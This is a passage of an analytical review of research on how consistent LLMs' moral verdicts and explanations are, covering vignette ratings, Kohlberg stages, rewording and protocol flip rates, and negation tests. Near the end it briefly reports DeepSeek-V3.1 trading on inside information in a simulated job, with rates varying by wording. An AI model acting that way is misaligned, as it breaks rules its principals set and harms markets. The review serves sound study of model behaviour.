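In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, a paper from the 2026 Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave 90 short vignettes to six models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3. Psychologists had written each vignette to describe an act that violates one moral foundation, such as care, loyalty or sanctity. In five separate rounds, the models rated how wrong each act was and justified the rating in one sentence. Oliver and colleagues found mostly stable moral profiles, both within each model and across the six.

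The stability figures, though, come from the ratings, not the explanations. Oliver and colleagues used an intraclass correlation, which here measures the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the vignettes rather than changes between rounds. It ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable ratings. The researchers don't report how often a model gave the same reason for the same vignette in all five rounds. They also told the models that their answers should reflect consistent moral reasoning, which may have encouraged the consistency they found.

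Word lists and a simple statistical classifier labelled the 2,700 justifications. The labels matched the vignette's intended foundation for 69% to 90% of care justifications, depending on the model, but for only 33% to 58% of loyalty justifications and 22% to 40% of sanctity justifications. Yet for five of the six models, sanctity had the most repeatable ratings. So a model's rating can be very steady even when its reason is hard to recognise. The models may have condemned the acts in the sanctity vignettes as harmful or disrespectful instead of degrading, or the classifier may have lacked the right vocabulary.

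Oliver and colleagues' study is decent evidence that ratings repeat under a fixed prompt, but weak evidence that reasons do, because the accuracy of its classifier is uncertain. They report 88.1% accuracy overall but between 61.8% and 76.4% for the individual models, and overall accuracy cannot be higher than the accuracy for every model. They also accepted a keyword label automatically whenever it matched the intended foundation, so the intended answers influenced the measured accuracy.

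### Considerations matched one by one

Zhu and Lazar take a more favourable view of models. They compared philosophers' and models' lists by matching individual considerations, such as a specific risk to a specific person, instead of broad categories. The philosophers' lists averaged about 23 points per dilemma. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three frontier models included 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, and those from four much smaller models included 81.2% to 86.2%. A lenient LLM judge may have inflated all these scores, but even allowing generously for that, the models and the philosophers clearly listed many of the same considerations.

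The models' surplus of unique considerations sounds as if they saw more of the moral problem than the philosophers did. But most of it is about how to conduct an analysis:

- Under "practical wisdom or framing", the models contributed 2,559 unique items and the philosophers 542.
- Under "epistemic humility", which covers uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective, the counts were 829 and 285.
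- Consequences, duties and rights, and role obligations together gave 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers.

The two sides were almost equal in the categories that most plainly contain moral reasons. Advice to separate fact from assumption is useful, but it applies to any dilemma and provides little evidence of a model's moral commitments. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of this content may not count as substantive moral considerations.

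In both the free-text studies and the lists, models draw on considerations people recognise. Russo and colleagues found that models draw on a narrower range than people do, but Zhu and Lazar found the range at least as broad. Much of that difference probably comes from the task, because a short justification shows which reason a model puts first, while a long list shows which reasons it can think of. Zhu and Lazar's results support this. When the small models wrote ordinary analyses instead of lists, they scored only 53.5 to 58.4 on the philosophers' criteria, and the frontier models scored 68.2 to 71.9. The scoring differed somewhat between the two tasks, but models evidently leave out considerations they can list.

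A model may have the information that a promise matters morally and still rarely mention it, as Machidon and colleagues found. Weighing the promise requires that information, but even a complete list of considerations would not show that the model gives the promise any weight.

The two studies agree only in part. Zhu and Lazar's philosophers raised slightly more unique points about relationships and trust than the models did (75 against 57). The models raised more about dignity (50 against 4), which fits Machidon and colleagues' finding about respect. But the models also raised far more about deception (185 against 23), while Machidon and colleagues found that models chose truthfulness less often than people. Zhu and Lazar compared models with philosophers who listed criteria, and Machidon and colleagues compared them with annotators who ticked boxes, so neither result shows how models compare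 with people in general.

### Kohlberg's stages and moral ventriloquism

Kasat and colleagues classified the type of argument a model used, not the consideration it cited. The best-known case in Kohlberg's research is the Heinz dilemma. Heinz's wife is dying, a druggist has the only drug that could save her, and Heinz cannot afford it. Kohlberg was interested in the reasons people gave for whether Heinz should steal it. The table gives a typical reason at each stage and the shares Kasat and colleagues report for models and people.

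| Stage | A typical reason in the Heinz case | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoiding punishment | He would go to prison | 0% | about 5% |
| 2. Self-interest | He needs his wife | 1% | about 10% |
| 3. Others' expectations | A good husband would do it | 3% | about 15% |
| 4. Law and social order | Society needs people to obey the law | 10% | about 50% |
| 5. Rights and social contract | Property law should give way to the right to live | 55% | about 15% |
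| 6. Universal principle | Anyone's life comes before anyone's property | 31% | about 5% |

The 13 models answered each of the six dilemmas with the plain question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. The average stage rose from 5.20 with the plain question to 5.61 with the philosopher instruction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every model averaged between 5.00 and 6.00.

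The charge of moral ventriloquism depends partly on the idea that a model that really reasoned would develop as people do, with small models at low stages and larger ones settling around Stage 4. There is little obvious reason to expect this, since a language model doesn't start out as a child who fears punishment. It learns from published arguments about ethics, which tend to appeal to rights and principles. Most adults may reason at Stage 4, but this doesn't make Stage 4 the mark of real reasoning, and Kohlberg himself thought the later stages were better. The source of the human figures is also doubtful, because Kasat and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment, which collected choices about which lives a self-driving car should spare and did not measure Kohlberg's stages.

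Kasat and colleagues cite the agreement between three LLM judges as a partial safeguard against scores that reflect vocabulary. The judges, based on GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, gave average scores ranging from 5.35 to 5.47. But judges can have the same average while disagreeing about individual responses, and three judges with similar alignment training could all be impressed by the same phrases. One of the paper's analyses found that models with denser and more complex prose received higher stages, as one would expect if style influenced the judges, but another found no significant relationship between syntactic complexity and stage. Human scores for even a hundred responses would have helped to check the judges' scores.

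The claim that models respond almost identically to every dilemma also needs scrutiny. Kasat and colleagues report an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model, but their appendix describes a calculation that treats the models as the subjects and the dilemmas as the raters, which would give one figure for the whole group. That figure would measure whether the models rank in a similar order on each dilemma, so it could be high even if one dilemma lowered every model's score by a full stage.

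The 0.90 figure is also hard to reconcile with the other published figures. The 13 model averages have a standard deviation of about 0.26 of a stage. For the correlation to reach 0.90, the leftover variation in a model's scores from one dilemma to another would need a standard deviation of less than 0.09. If each score averages three prompt conditions, a change of one stage in one condition moves the score by 0.33. Elsewhere, Kasat and colleagues describe the correlation for DeepSeek V3.1 as notably low, although they say that every model exceeded 0.90. The small differences between the average stages of the six dilemmas are better evidence of uniformity than the correlations.

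Other numbers conflict as well. Kasat and colleagues measure the distance between each model's distribution of stages and the human one by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 for distributions with no overlap. One caption gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76, while another puts every model above 0.60. The overall results place 10% of responses at Stage 4, but a chart of individual models shows Stage 4 responses only for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, at about 11% each, which would come to less than 2% overall. These inconsistencies don't reverse the finding, since the models look even more concentrated in the top two stages in the chart, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure of 86%.

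Kasat and colleagues also report "moral decoupling", in which a model pairs a high-stage justification with a choice that they associate with Stage 3 or 4. Reasons and choices were fairly well aligned overall (Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was 0.61). The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, which their developers had trained specifically to reason. If a model's justification supported a patient's right to know but its recommendation was that the doctor lie, this would be strong evidence that the two were disconnected.

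In Kohlberg's theory, stages apply to the reasons for a choice rather than the choice itself. Someone can refuse to steal a drug because they fear prison or because they believe nobody may take what others have a right to. In one chart, Kasat and colleagues treat breaking a rule as the principled choice that Stage 5 and 6 reasoning should lead to. On the doctor dilemma, nearly all the models followed the rule, which presumably means telling the patient the truth. A model could defend that choice by appealing to the patient's rights, yet by this standard its reasoning would look decoupled from its choice. A sounder test would check whether each explanation supports the choice that comes with it, whatever the explanation's stage.

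The same chart shows that the models' choices varied with the dilemma, even though the type of argument they gave hardly changed. They broke the rule almost every time in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, followed it almost every time in the doctor dilemma, and were divided on the Heinz and lifeboat dilemmas. They may be responding to the details of each case and explaining their verdicts in similar moral language, or they may have learned the usual answer to each of six famous dilemmas.

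### Sameness outside ethics

Models also give similar responses when no moral question is involved. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as describing a range of phone cases or writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. The average cosine similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models used identical phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote for the phone cases.

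These scores look high partly because every response answers the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models. The median similarity was about 0.11 for responses to different requests, but 0.70 to 0.72 for responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. An average similarity of 0.75 between two models' explanations of the same dilemma could therefore be mostly due to the dilemma.

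When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the ideas in the responses, they still found convergence. Time was compared to a river in 90.2% of responses from the 43 models and in 80.5% of a fresh set from 15 other models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so the figure for a typical topic would be lower. Models can converge on an idea, such as the river comparison, without valuing it, so convergence on harm or autonomy doesn't by itself require a moral commitment.

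These results would make a better baseline if they included people. Time as a river is an old metaphor, and a large group of people might also choose it most of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid online participants but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they leave open whether models' answers to such requests are more alike than people's. Machidon and colleagues include a human comparison, which makes their result more informative than a high similarity score alone, even with only a few annotators.

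### Competing causes

Chance matches on a short list of principles account for some of the agreement, but people chose from the same ten and agreed much less than the frontier models did. Harm and respect together made up about 60% of the choices in both groups, so the models did not rely more heavily on one or two principles than people did. The list may still have raised the models' Jaccard scores if they tended to tick a similar number of principles each time and people did not. Russo and colleagues' results are evidence against the list being the full explanation, because the models concentrated on a few values even when 60 were available.

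The dilemma itself also supplies many of the reasons. Oliver and colleagues' vignettes are an extreme case, because each contains little besides a violation of a chosen foundation. A model that names the violation may just be describing what it has read. The large overlap between models and philosophers in Zhu and Lazar's study probably has the same cause, since a dilemma about a patient's secret will make almost anyone mention confidentiality. This can explain why models share reasons with people, but not on its own why three frontier models share more reasons with one another than people do, because the people read the same cases.

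The remaining explanation is something the models share and people lack, and shared training text is an obvious candidate. Developers draw on much of the same public writing, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may also learn from text that other models produced. But if shared training were the main cause, the four open models in Machidon and colleagues' study should have agreed most, because they all belong to the Gemma family or derive from it. They agreed less than the three frontier models on every kind of reason. This may be because smaller models answer less consistently, but the study didn't repeat identical prompts, so we can't tell how much inconsistency lowered their agreement score.

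Similar alignment training is the other main possible cause. Developers want assistants that respect the user's choices, present both sides and admit uncertainty, and the models' explanations often emphasize these same things. Prompting can also change the pattern. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with sets of values sampled from people's reasons on the same topic, the variety of values in the explanations rose by 13.1%. So part of the narrowness is a default rather than a limit on what the models can say, as one would expect if training had taught them a preferred style.

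The direct evidence for an effect of alignment training is weaker than Kasat and colleagues suggest. They found that the type of training had no significant overall effect on stage (p = 0.065). They also use Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model, as a partial control because it should have had less training on moral replies. Its moral vocabulary was sparser. They say its stage scores were also lower, but its average stage was 5.33, compared with 5.00 for the general-purpose Qwen3-32B. On these numbers, alignment training may have enriched the vocabulary without producing the high-stage arguments, which the models could have learned from ordinary text.

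A cleaner test would give the same dilemmas to a model before alignment training and to the assistant its developers made from it, then code both sets of reasons in the same way. If autonomy made up 5% of the reasons before alignment training and 22% afterwards, that training would be the likely cause. None of these moral studies makes that comparison, and even a clear result would not show whether the explanations reflect stable moral commitments.

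Small changes to a case would better address that question. In the toll-booth exchange, the excuse could become "No because I borrowed this car", which is just as irrelevant to the toll but involves no crime. If the models then switched from "morally wrong" to "irrelevant", they probably chose "morally wrong" because of the theft. If they still chose "morally wrong", they were probably using it as a label for any bad excuse, and their agreement would be little evidence of what they treat as morally important.

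## Experiments that reword the dilemma or change the task set-up

To test whether a moral commitment survives rewording, researchers usually compare a model's verdicts rather than its explanations, because a program can compare two labels far more easily than two arguments. The results are still relevant to explanations, because if adding a sentence about the weather changes whether a model blames someone, the moral reasons it gives can't be the whole basis of its verdict.

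### How the experiments work

Researchers first decide which facts of a case matter morally. Then, often with a language model's help, they write variants of the case that keep those facts, and people read a sample to check that the facts are unchanged. The model under test judges the original and every variant. The flip rate is the share of variants that get a different verdict from the original.

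The researchers also repeat the unchanged prompt to find the noise floor, which is how often the model's answer changes by chance. This rate varies a lot between models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer to identical moral prompts 98.8% of the time, and a model called Luna 85.6% of the time. If changing the prompt flipped 14% of answers, that could be chance for Luna but would be a clear sign that Sonnet is sensitive to the change. Luna's average position across the questions barely moved, though, so a model's answers to single questions can vary while its average stays steady.

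Asking the same question many times gives a finer measure. If there are *K* possible verdicts and *p*ₖ is the share of answers that give verdict *k*, the normalized entropy is

NE = −(1 / log *K*) × Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Normalized entropy is 0 when the model always gives the same verdict and 1 when it gives all *K* possible verdicts equally often. With five possible verdicts and 15 answers, it is about 0.15 if 14 answers agree and one differs, and about 0.31 if 12 agree and the other three share a different verdict.

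### Uncertainty or sensitivity to wording

A model's verdict on a dilemma can change between wordings for two reasons. The model may be undecided, in which case its verdict also varies when the same wording is repeated, or the wording may influence the verdict. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, developed a way to separate these causes. They gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios, about half with an obvious answer and half ambiguous. They asked about each scenario in six ways, using three types of question and presenting the two actions in both orders for each type. The model had to choose A or B, repeat the action it preferred, or answer yes or no when asked whether it preferred one action to the other.

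The researchers asked each form five or ten times and calculated two scores. QF-E is the average entropy of the answers within a form, so it measures uncertainty. QF-C measures consistency between forms, and is 1 minus the average divergence of each form's answers from the pooled answers. Together they account for all the variation in the pooled answers:

entropy of the pooled answers = QF-E + (1 − QF-C)

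Suppose we ask two models whether to tell a white lie, using six forms of the question. The first always answers yes to three forms and no to the other three. The second is split evenly on all six. Both answer yes 50% of the time overall, but the first model's variation comes entirely from the form of the question and the second's entirely from uncertainty.

Among the smallest models Scherrer and colleagues tested, three from OpenAI were confident under each question form but changed their answers between forms, as they would if they were following lexical patterns. Scherrer and colleagues also suspect that these models didn't fully understand the instructions. Small models from Google and BigScience were similarly uncertain under every form. Most of the models tested were uncertain on the ambiguous scenarios, but GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and a few others had clear preferences, with an average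 split of roughly 80 to 20. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) found that later models still had trouble with ambiguous scenarios. Changing the question type made little difference to their consistency on the easy scenarios but markedly lowered it on the hard ones.

Consistency can also improve without any improvement in moral judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue about ethics by reinforcement learning, using rewards it assigned itself. Before this training, reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts on Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios, compared with 6.6% afterwards. But the model did not become more impartial. When given both sides of the same conflict, each told by that side's own narrator, it agreed with both narrators 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training.

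### Small edits to real dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, applied the method to longer and messier cases. They collected 2,939 posts about personal conflicts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum. The posts date from early 2025, which made it less likely that the models had seen them in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote eleven variants of each post:

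- Three surface edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added an irrelevant sentence.
- Six persuasion cues added a remark meant to shift blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".
- Two changes of narrator retold the post without the forum's slang, once in the first person and once in the third.

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged every version and explained each verdict in one paragraph. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

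| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Changed narrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits falls largely within the noise floor. This is true on average, but GPT-4.1's flip rate for surface edits (7.3%) is nearly twice its noise floor (3.9%), while DeepSeek's (8.2%) is well below its own (13.4%). It would be strange if DeepSeek were more consistent when the text changed than when it stayed the same.

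This is because the two rates are calculated differently. A dilemma counts towards the noise floor if three runs of the original post did not all give the same verdict. A flip is a single verdict on a variant that differs from the most common verdict in those three runs. Three runs are more likely to include a stray verdict than one. If a model gave its usual verdict 95% of the time and one other verdict 5% of the time, the three runs would differ on 14% of dilemmas, but a variant that changed nothing would flip the verdict only about 6% of the time.

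More generally, if a model gives only two different verdicts on each dilemma, chance alone produces a flip rate between one-third and two-thirds of this noise floor, or 1.3% to 2.6% for GPT-4.1 and 4.5% to 8.9% for DeepSeek. On that assumption, chance could explain all of DeepSeek's surface flips, but GPT-4.1, Claude and Qwen flip more often than chance would produce. Surface edits therefore probably change some verdicts, though only a few in every hundred.

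Some of those edits may have removed relevant facts. One deleted the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image. But adding trivia, such as a sentence about unusually warm weather, removed no facts and still flipped 8.1% of verdicts, slightly more than removing a sentence did.

In the human check, two reviewers read 100 variants and agreed that the core conflict survived in all of them, but they disagreed about smaller changes. One noted unintended changes in 19 variants and the other in 8, and their agreement rate implies that they flagged only one variant in common. Most of these changes were minor, such as a shift in tone, but a study of wording needs to control such changes.

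The flips were concentrated in dilemmas on which a model's answers already varied. The correlation between a dilemma's normalized entropy, which measures this variation, and its flip rate ranges from 0.37 to 0.71 across models in the paper's abstract, but from 0.23 to 0.49 in its main text. The lower range is safer to rely on because the main text explains how the researchers kept the runs used to measure entropy separate from the baseline run. Either range supports the conclusion that rewording mostly affects close calls.

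The flip rates for each type of verdict are less reliable. "No one at fault" verdicts flip 30.2% of the time in one passage and 54.0% in another. The second passage also gives flip rates of 50.6% for verdicts blaming everyone, 29.8% for those blaming the narrator and 8.9% for those blaming the other party. Since 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other party, these rates imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, unless many verdicts were requests for information. The reported overall rate for the content changes is only 12.4%. The ranking is plausible, but the percentages can't all describe the same set of judgments.

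### A claim of innocence

Changing a single sentence sometimes changed whom the models blamed. In one post, a man wrote that his girlfriend often had severe anxiety after caffeine. When she asked him to make her Earl Grey tea, he asked whether she was sure and tried to change her mind, and she felt judged. He ended the post by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three models blamed no one and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. One variant replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," and the three models that had blamed no one then blamed him. Claude's explanation called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek's faulted him for not respecting her autonomy.

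Her autonomy was equally at stake in the original, where he acknowledges that she is an adult who can make her own decisions. A fixed weight for autonomy would not by itself explain why he deserved blame only in the variant. But the edit is morally relevant, because his doubt suggests that he raised the subject gently and would listen to her, while his certainty suggests that he might do it again. A human reader might also judge him more harshly in the variant, even though he did the same thing.

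The caffeine case is far more extreme than the typical effect. Across all the posts, self-justifying remarks raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Reports that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3 points. A change may be reasonable here, because friends who know both parties may have noticed something the post leaves out.

### Whether the narrator should matter

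The 24.3% flip rate for a changed narrator is weaker evidence than it appears that models respond to how a story is told, because most of the effect occurred without any change of perspective. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person variants kept the same speaker, removed references to the forum, and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" These variants flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person variants.

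A likely cause is that the instructions changed too. The prompts in the paper's appendix differ between conditions, although its main text describes the instructions as identical. For the original posts, the prompt named the forum and offered its labels, such as "You're the Asshole" and "Everyone Sucks Here". For the retold posts, it asked for an analysis of an ethical dilemma and offered labels such as "at fault" and "everyone at fault". Someone can be partly at fault in a quarrel without being an asshole, so a model could reasonably give different verdicts under the two sets of labels. The verdicts moved towards blaming everyone or no one, which fits this explanation. To separate the two causes, researchers could give the models the original posts with the new labels, and the retold posts with the old ones.

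There is also a good argument that the narrator is morally relevant. Someone who writes "my brother ignored me for weeks" is an interested party, so a sensible reader allows for some bias. "The brother ignored the main person for weeks" presents the same event as established fact. The two versions therefore give the reader different evidence, and a moral commitment doesn't require the same verdict on both.

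Retelling can also lose facts. In one post, the narrator's former boyfriend gave them a gaming chair because they needed one, and told them after the breakup to keep it. The third-person version, as printed in the paper, omits the breakup. This matters because an ex who says "keep it" has plainly given up his claim. The printed text may be abridged, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva present it as a case in which at least three of the four models changed their verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. Its rewriting prompt requires every material fact to be kept, and its LLM judge counts a difference only if the two replies assign fault for the act differently, not if one just opens more sympathetically.

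Other studies that changed perspective altered more than the grammar, sometimes by giving the model a side to take. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o judged the narrator more favourably when told to imagine being the narrator (a score of 3.30) than when judging from outside (2.72), and less favourably when told to imagine being the narrator's opponent (1.82). *ABHBench* (2026) put models in the position of an android and then described the same choices in the third person. In one decision, the rate at which Mistral Small 3.2 chose to shoot rose from 39.0% to 91.5%, while six other models changed little, so the effect evidently depends on the model as well as the wording.

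People's moral judgments also shift with wording and order, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models' judgments shift more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had people check the variants but didn't ask them to judge who was at fault in each one, so their flip rates can't show that models are more fragile than human readers.

### Changing the instructions

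Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the dilemma fixed and changed the protocol. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed the order. A second moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message where developers tell a model how to behave, but it also shortened the label definitions. A third gave the model only the post, with no instructions.

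On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on identical prompts, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, compared with only 11% of Claude's.

Asking for the explanation before the verdict produced more verdicts that blamed everyone or no one (20.5%, against 15.2% when the verdict came first). The order should make little difference if a model weighs the same considerations in the same way before and after committing itself to a verdict. Perhaps writing about both parties first makes a verdict of shared responsibility more likely, while a model that has already blamed one of them goes on to explain that choice.

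Van Nuenen and Sachdeva claim that protocol matters more than any other factor, but their comparison uses different samples. The protocol sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts. The flip rates for edited posts came from the full collection, which consisted mostly of posts where the models blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the hardest to change. The protocol sample would therefore have produced more flips than the full collection, and probably more noise, under almost any change. Its results are good evidence that protocol matters, but not that it matters more than the narrator or the choice of labels.

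The highest flip rate, 55.0%, came when the models were given no instructions, and it is also the least certain. The models replied with free-form advice, which GPT-4.1 mini sorted into the five verdicts, though elsewhere the paper names Gemini as the classifier. On a small validation set, the classifier agreed with two human annotators only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time. It found no verdict in 40% of replies, compared with 15% to 19% for the humans.

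It agreed with people much better on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Verdicts that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2% with the standard prompt to 9.2% without instructions. Ordinary users rarely supply a list of labels, so the rate they see is probably closer to 9.2%. The drop may reflect tact more than a different moral judgment, since a friend who thinks you behaved badly may also start with practical advice.

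The abstract and the main text also seem to give different figures for agreement across protocols. The abstract reports that only 35.7% of verdicts matched across all three protocols, while the main text reports that 35.2% changed, which would leave about 65% matching. This is probably because the abstract counts the version without instructions as one of the three and the main text counts only the structured prompts.

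Users would want some changes in the task set-up to affect a model's answers. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) allowed 12 models to choose a compromise or a new solution instead of either side of a dilemma. All 12 did so less often when the prompt no longer told them to consider feasibility and conflict resolution. Naming those criteria changes the question, so a responsive model should change its answer. It has no such reason to do so when the same instructions move from one message to another. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) tests another change that gives a model no such reason, by asking whether someone in a moral dilemma should *not* do something and then reversing the answer.

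### Confidence in the explanations

Retelling the posts also changed how confident the explanations sounded. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted words such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtracted hedges such as "perhaps" and "seems", and divided by the length of the text. The score rose by 0.048 per 100 words for the first-person versions and by 0.082 for the third-person versions. They warn that how a user tells a story may affect how authoritatively a model delivers its advice.

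That warning is much stronger than the effect justifies. The explanations averaged about 90 words, so an increase of 0.082 amounts to one more confident word, or one fewer hedge, in every 13 explanations. Even this small change may have come from the instructions, since the prompts for the retold posts asked for "a clear judgment" and the prompt for the originals did not. The count does illustrate that an explanation's tone can change while its reasons stay the same, since adding "clearly" to a sentence about autonomy doesn't add a new consideration.

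### Longer reasoning

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 1,200 original and edited posts to test whether writing a chain of thought before answering makes a model less sensitive to irrelevant differences between protocols. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols in 69.2% of cases with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3, did so in 61.3% of cases, compared with 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1 (78.4% against 58.9%), but those models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to reasoning.

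The researchers also examined 9,831 chains of thought for verification, in which a model reconsiders its first view, checks its logic, or builds the best case for the person it is inclined to blame. Verdicts were less stable where models verified more. They agreed across the three protocols 37.9% of the time when verification appeared under all of them, compared with 76.2% when it never appeared. Different models tended to verify on the same dilemmas, so difficult cases probably cause both the verification and the changes of verdict.

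It is unclear how common verification was, because the main text reports it in 45.8% of the chains of thought and the appendix in 85.6%, with serious reconsideration in about a third of the latter. Claude reconsidered seriously in half of its chains, far more often than the other models, yet thinking improved its consistency by only 1.4 percentage points. In 58.3% of all chains, the model leaned towards a verdict in the first third of its analysis, before giving both parties balanced consideration. Counting these patterns can't show whether the later text still influenced the verdict, which is a question of faithfulness.

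### Results from newer models

The four main models in the Reddit study date from late 2024 and early 2025. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, the independent researcher Sai Sourabh Madur tested later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each answered 100 short scenarios three times in an "instant" mode, with reasoning off or at a minimum, and three times in a thinking mode. Each model's verdicts matched on at least nine of the ten paraphrased pairs in both modes, so Madur rejects the hypothesis that rewording causes more than trivial changes.

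Madur's results are closer to the Reddit results than they first appear. Across the five models and two modes, six of the 100 comparisons produced different verdicts, compared with a flip rate of 7.5% for surface edits on Reddit. Madur's paraphrases reworded the whole scenario rather than a single detail, so a similar rate may still be an improvement. But his test was also easier. He used the majority of three answers, which removes much of the noise, and scored a two-way verdict instead of five categories. Many of his 100 scenarios also come from well-known philosophical examples, and he acknowledges that the models may have memorised the usual answers to some of them.

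The same study reports near-random agreement between models on hard cases. In instant mode, agreement was high over all 100 scenarios (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78), but alpha fell to 0.08 on the 21 scenarios where at least one model disagreed with the rest. Much of that fall comes from the selection, since removing every unanimous case is bound to lower agreement. With five models, a four-to-one split leaves six of the ten pairs in agreement, and a three-to-two split leaves four. The 21 scenarios averaged 5.4 agreeing pairs, so in about 15 of them a single model disagreed with the other four.

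Models can disagree with each other even if each is highly consistent. One model might always permit torture to find a ticking bomb and another always forbid it, however the question is worded. The disagreement would then reflect a difference in which considerations affect their verdicts. Ten paraphrased pairs can't establish that the models disagreed for this reason, especially as Madur doesn't report consistency separately for the disputed scenarios. The Reddit results suggest that rewording would have the most effect on close calls.

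Thinking made the models agree somewhat more on the disputed scenarios, raising the average number of model pairs that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7. Madur treats this increase as suggestive because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons he made. Thinking also introduced disagreement on four scenarios where all five models had agreed.

The models were less consistent about their reasons than about their verdicts. Each answer named the ethical framework behind it, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties). Switching from instant to thinking mode changed the verdict on 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the framework on 9% to 19%. Part of this is noise, since the framework varied between identical repeats on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and the verdict on no more than seven. But instability on identical prompts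 is also evidence against reading the named framework as a fixed commitment. The verdict can stay the same when the framework changes because utilitarian and deontological arguments often support the same act.

Broader tendencies may survive rewording as well. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured whether models favour or turn against a person in a dilemma when told who that person is. The overall asymmetry persisted across three rewordings of the question, tested on six models and 20 dilemmas. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Madur also tested. An overall tendency can persist even if some individual verdicts change, as Luna's steady average also illustrates.

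High consistency on short questions may not extend to longer tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave matching verdicts on all ten of Madur's pairs in instant mode and on nine in thinking mode. Libert and colleagues placed the same model in a simulated trading job where it could act on inside information, then varied details such as the company's name, the format of the messages and the wording. Its rate of rule-breaking varied by up to 70.7 percentage points across versions, and by up to 49.5 points when only the wording changed. Other models refused to trade on the information in nearly every version. Libert and colleagues note that these models may be robustly disposed against insider trading, or may have learned to recognise the scenario, which other researchers had already published.

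## Experiments with negation, answer format and language

Critics of most rewording experiments can argue that the edit changed something relevant, such as how certain the narrator sounds. Negation leaves much less room for this argument, because the logical relation between "they should" and "they should not" is clear in advance. If a model thinks a woman should report her colleague, then to be consistent it has to agree with "She should report him" and disagree with "She should not report him". The facts of the case stay the same, and the two proposals differ only in the word "not".

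Changing the answer format allows a similar test, since labeling two options "A" and "B" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" adds no moral consideration. Translation is a less clear test, because the language of a question may indicate something about the person asking it.

### Four versions of one proposal

Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun of Kenyon College tested negation in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, two from each of seven fields, including medicine, finance and the military. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The model read one of four proposals and had to answer "agree" or "disagree":

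- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

Each model received every version of every dilemma 30 times, for a total of 26,880 requests. Only the first two proposals isolate negation. The other two also bring in the daughter, and someone could reject the last one simply because it sounds heartless.

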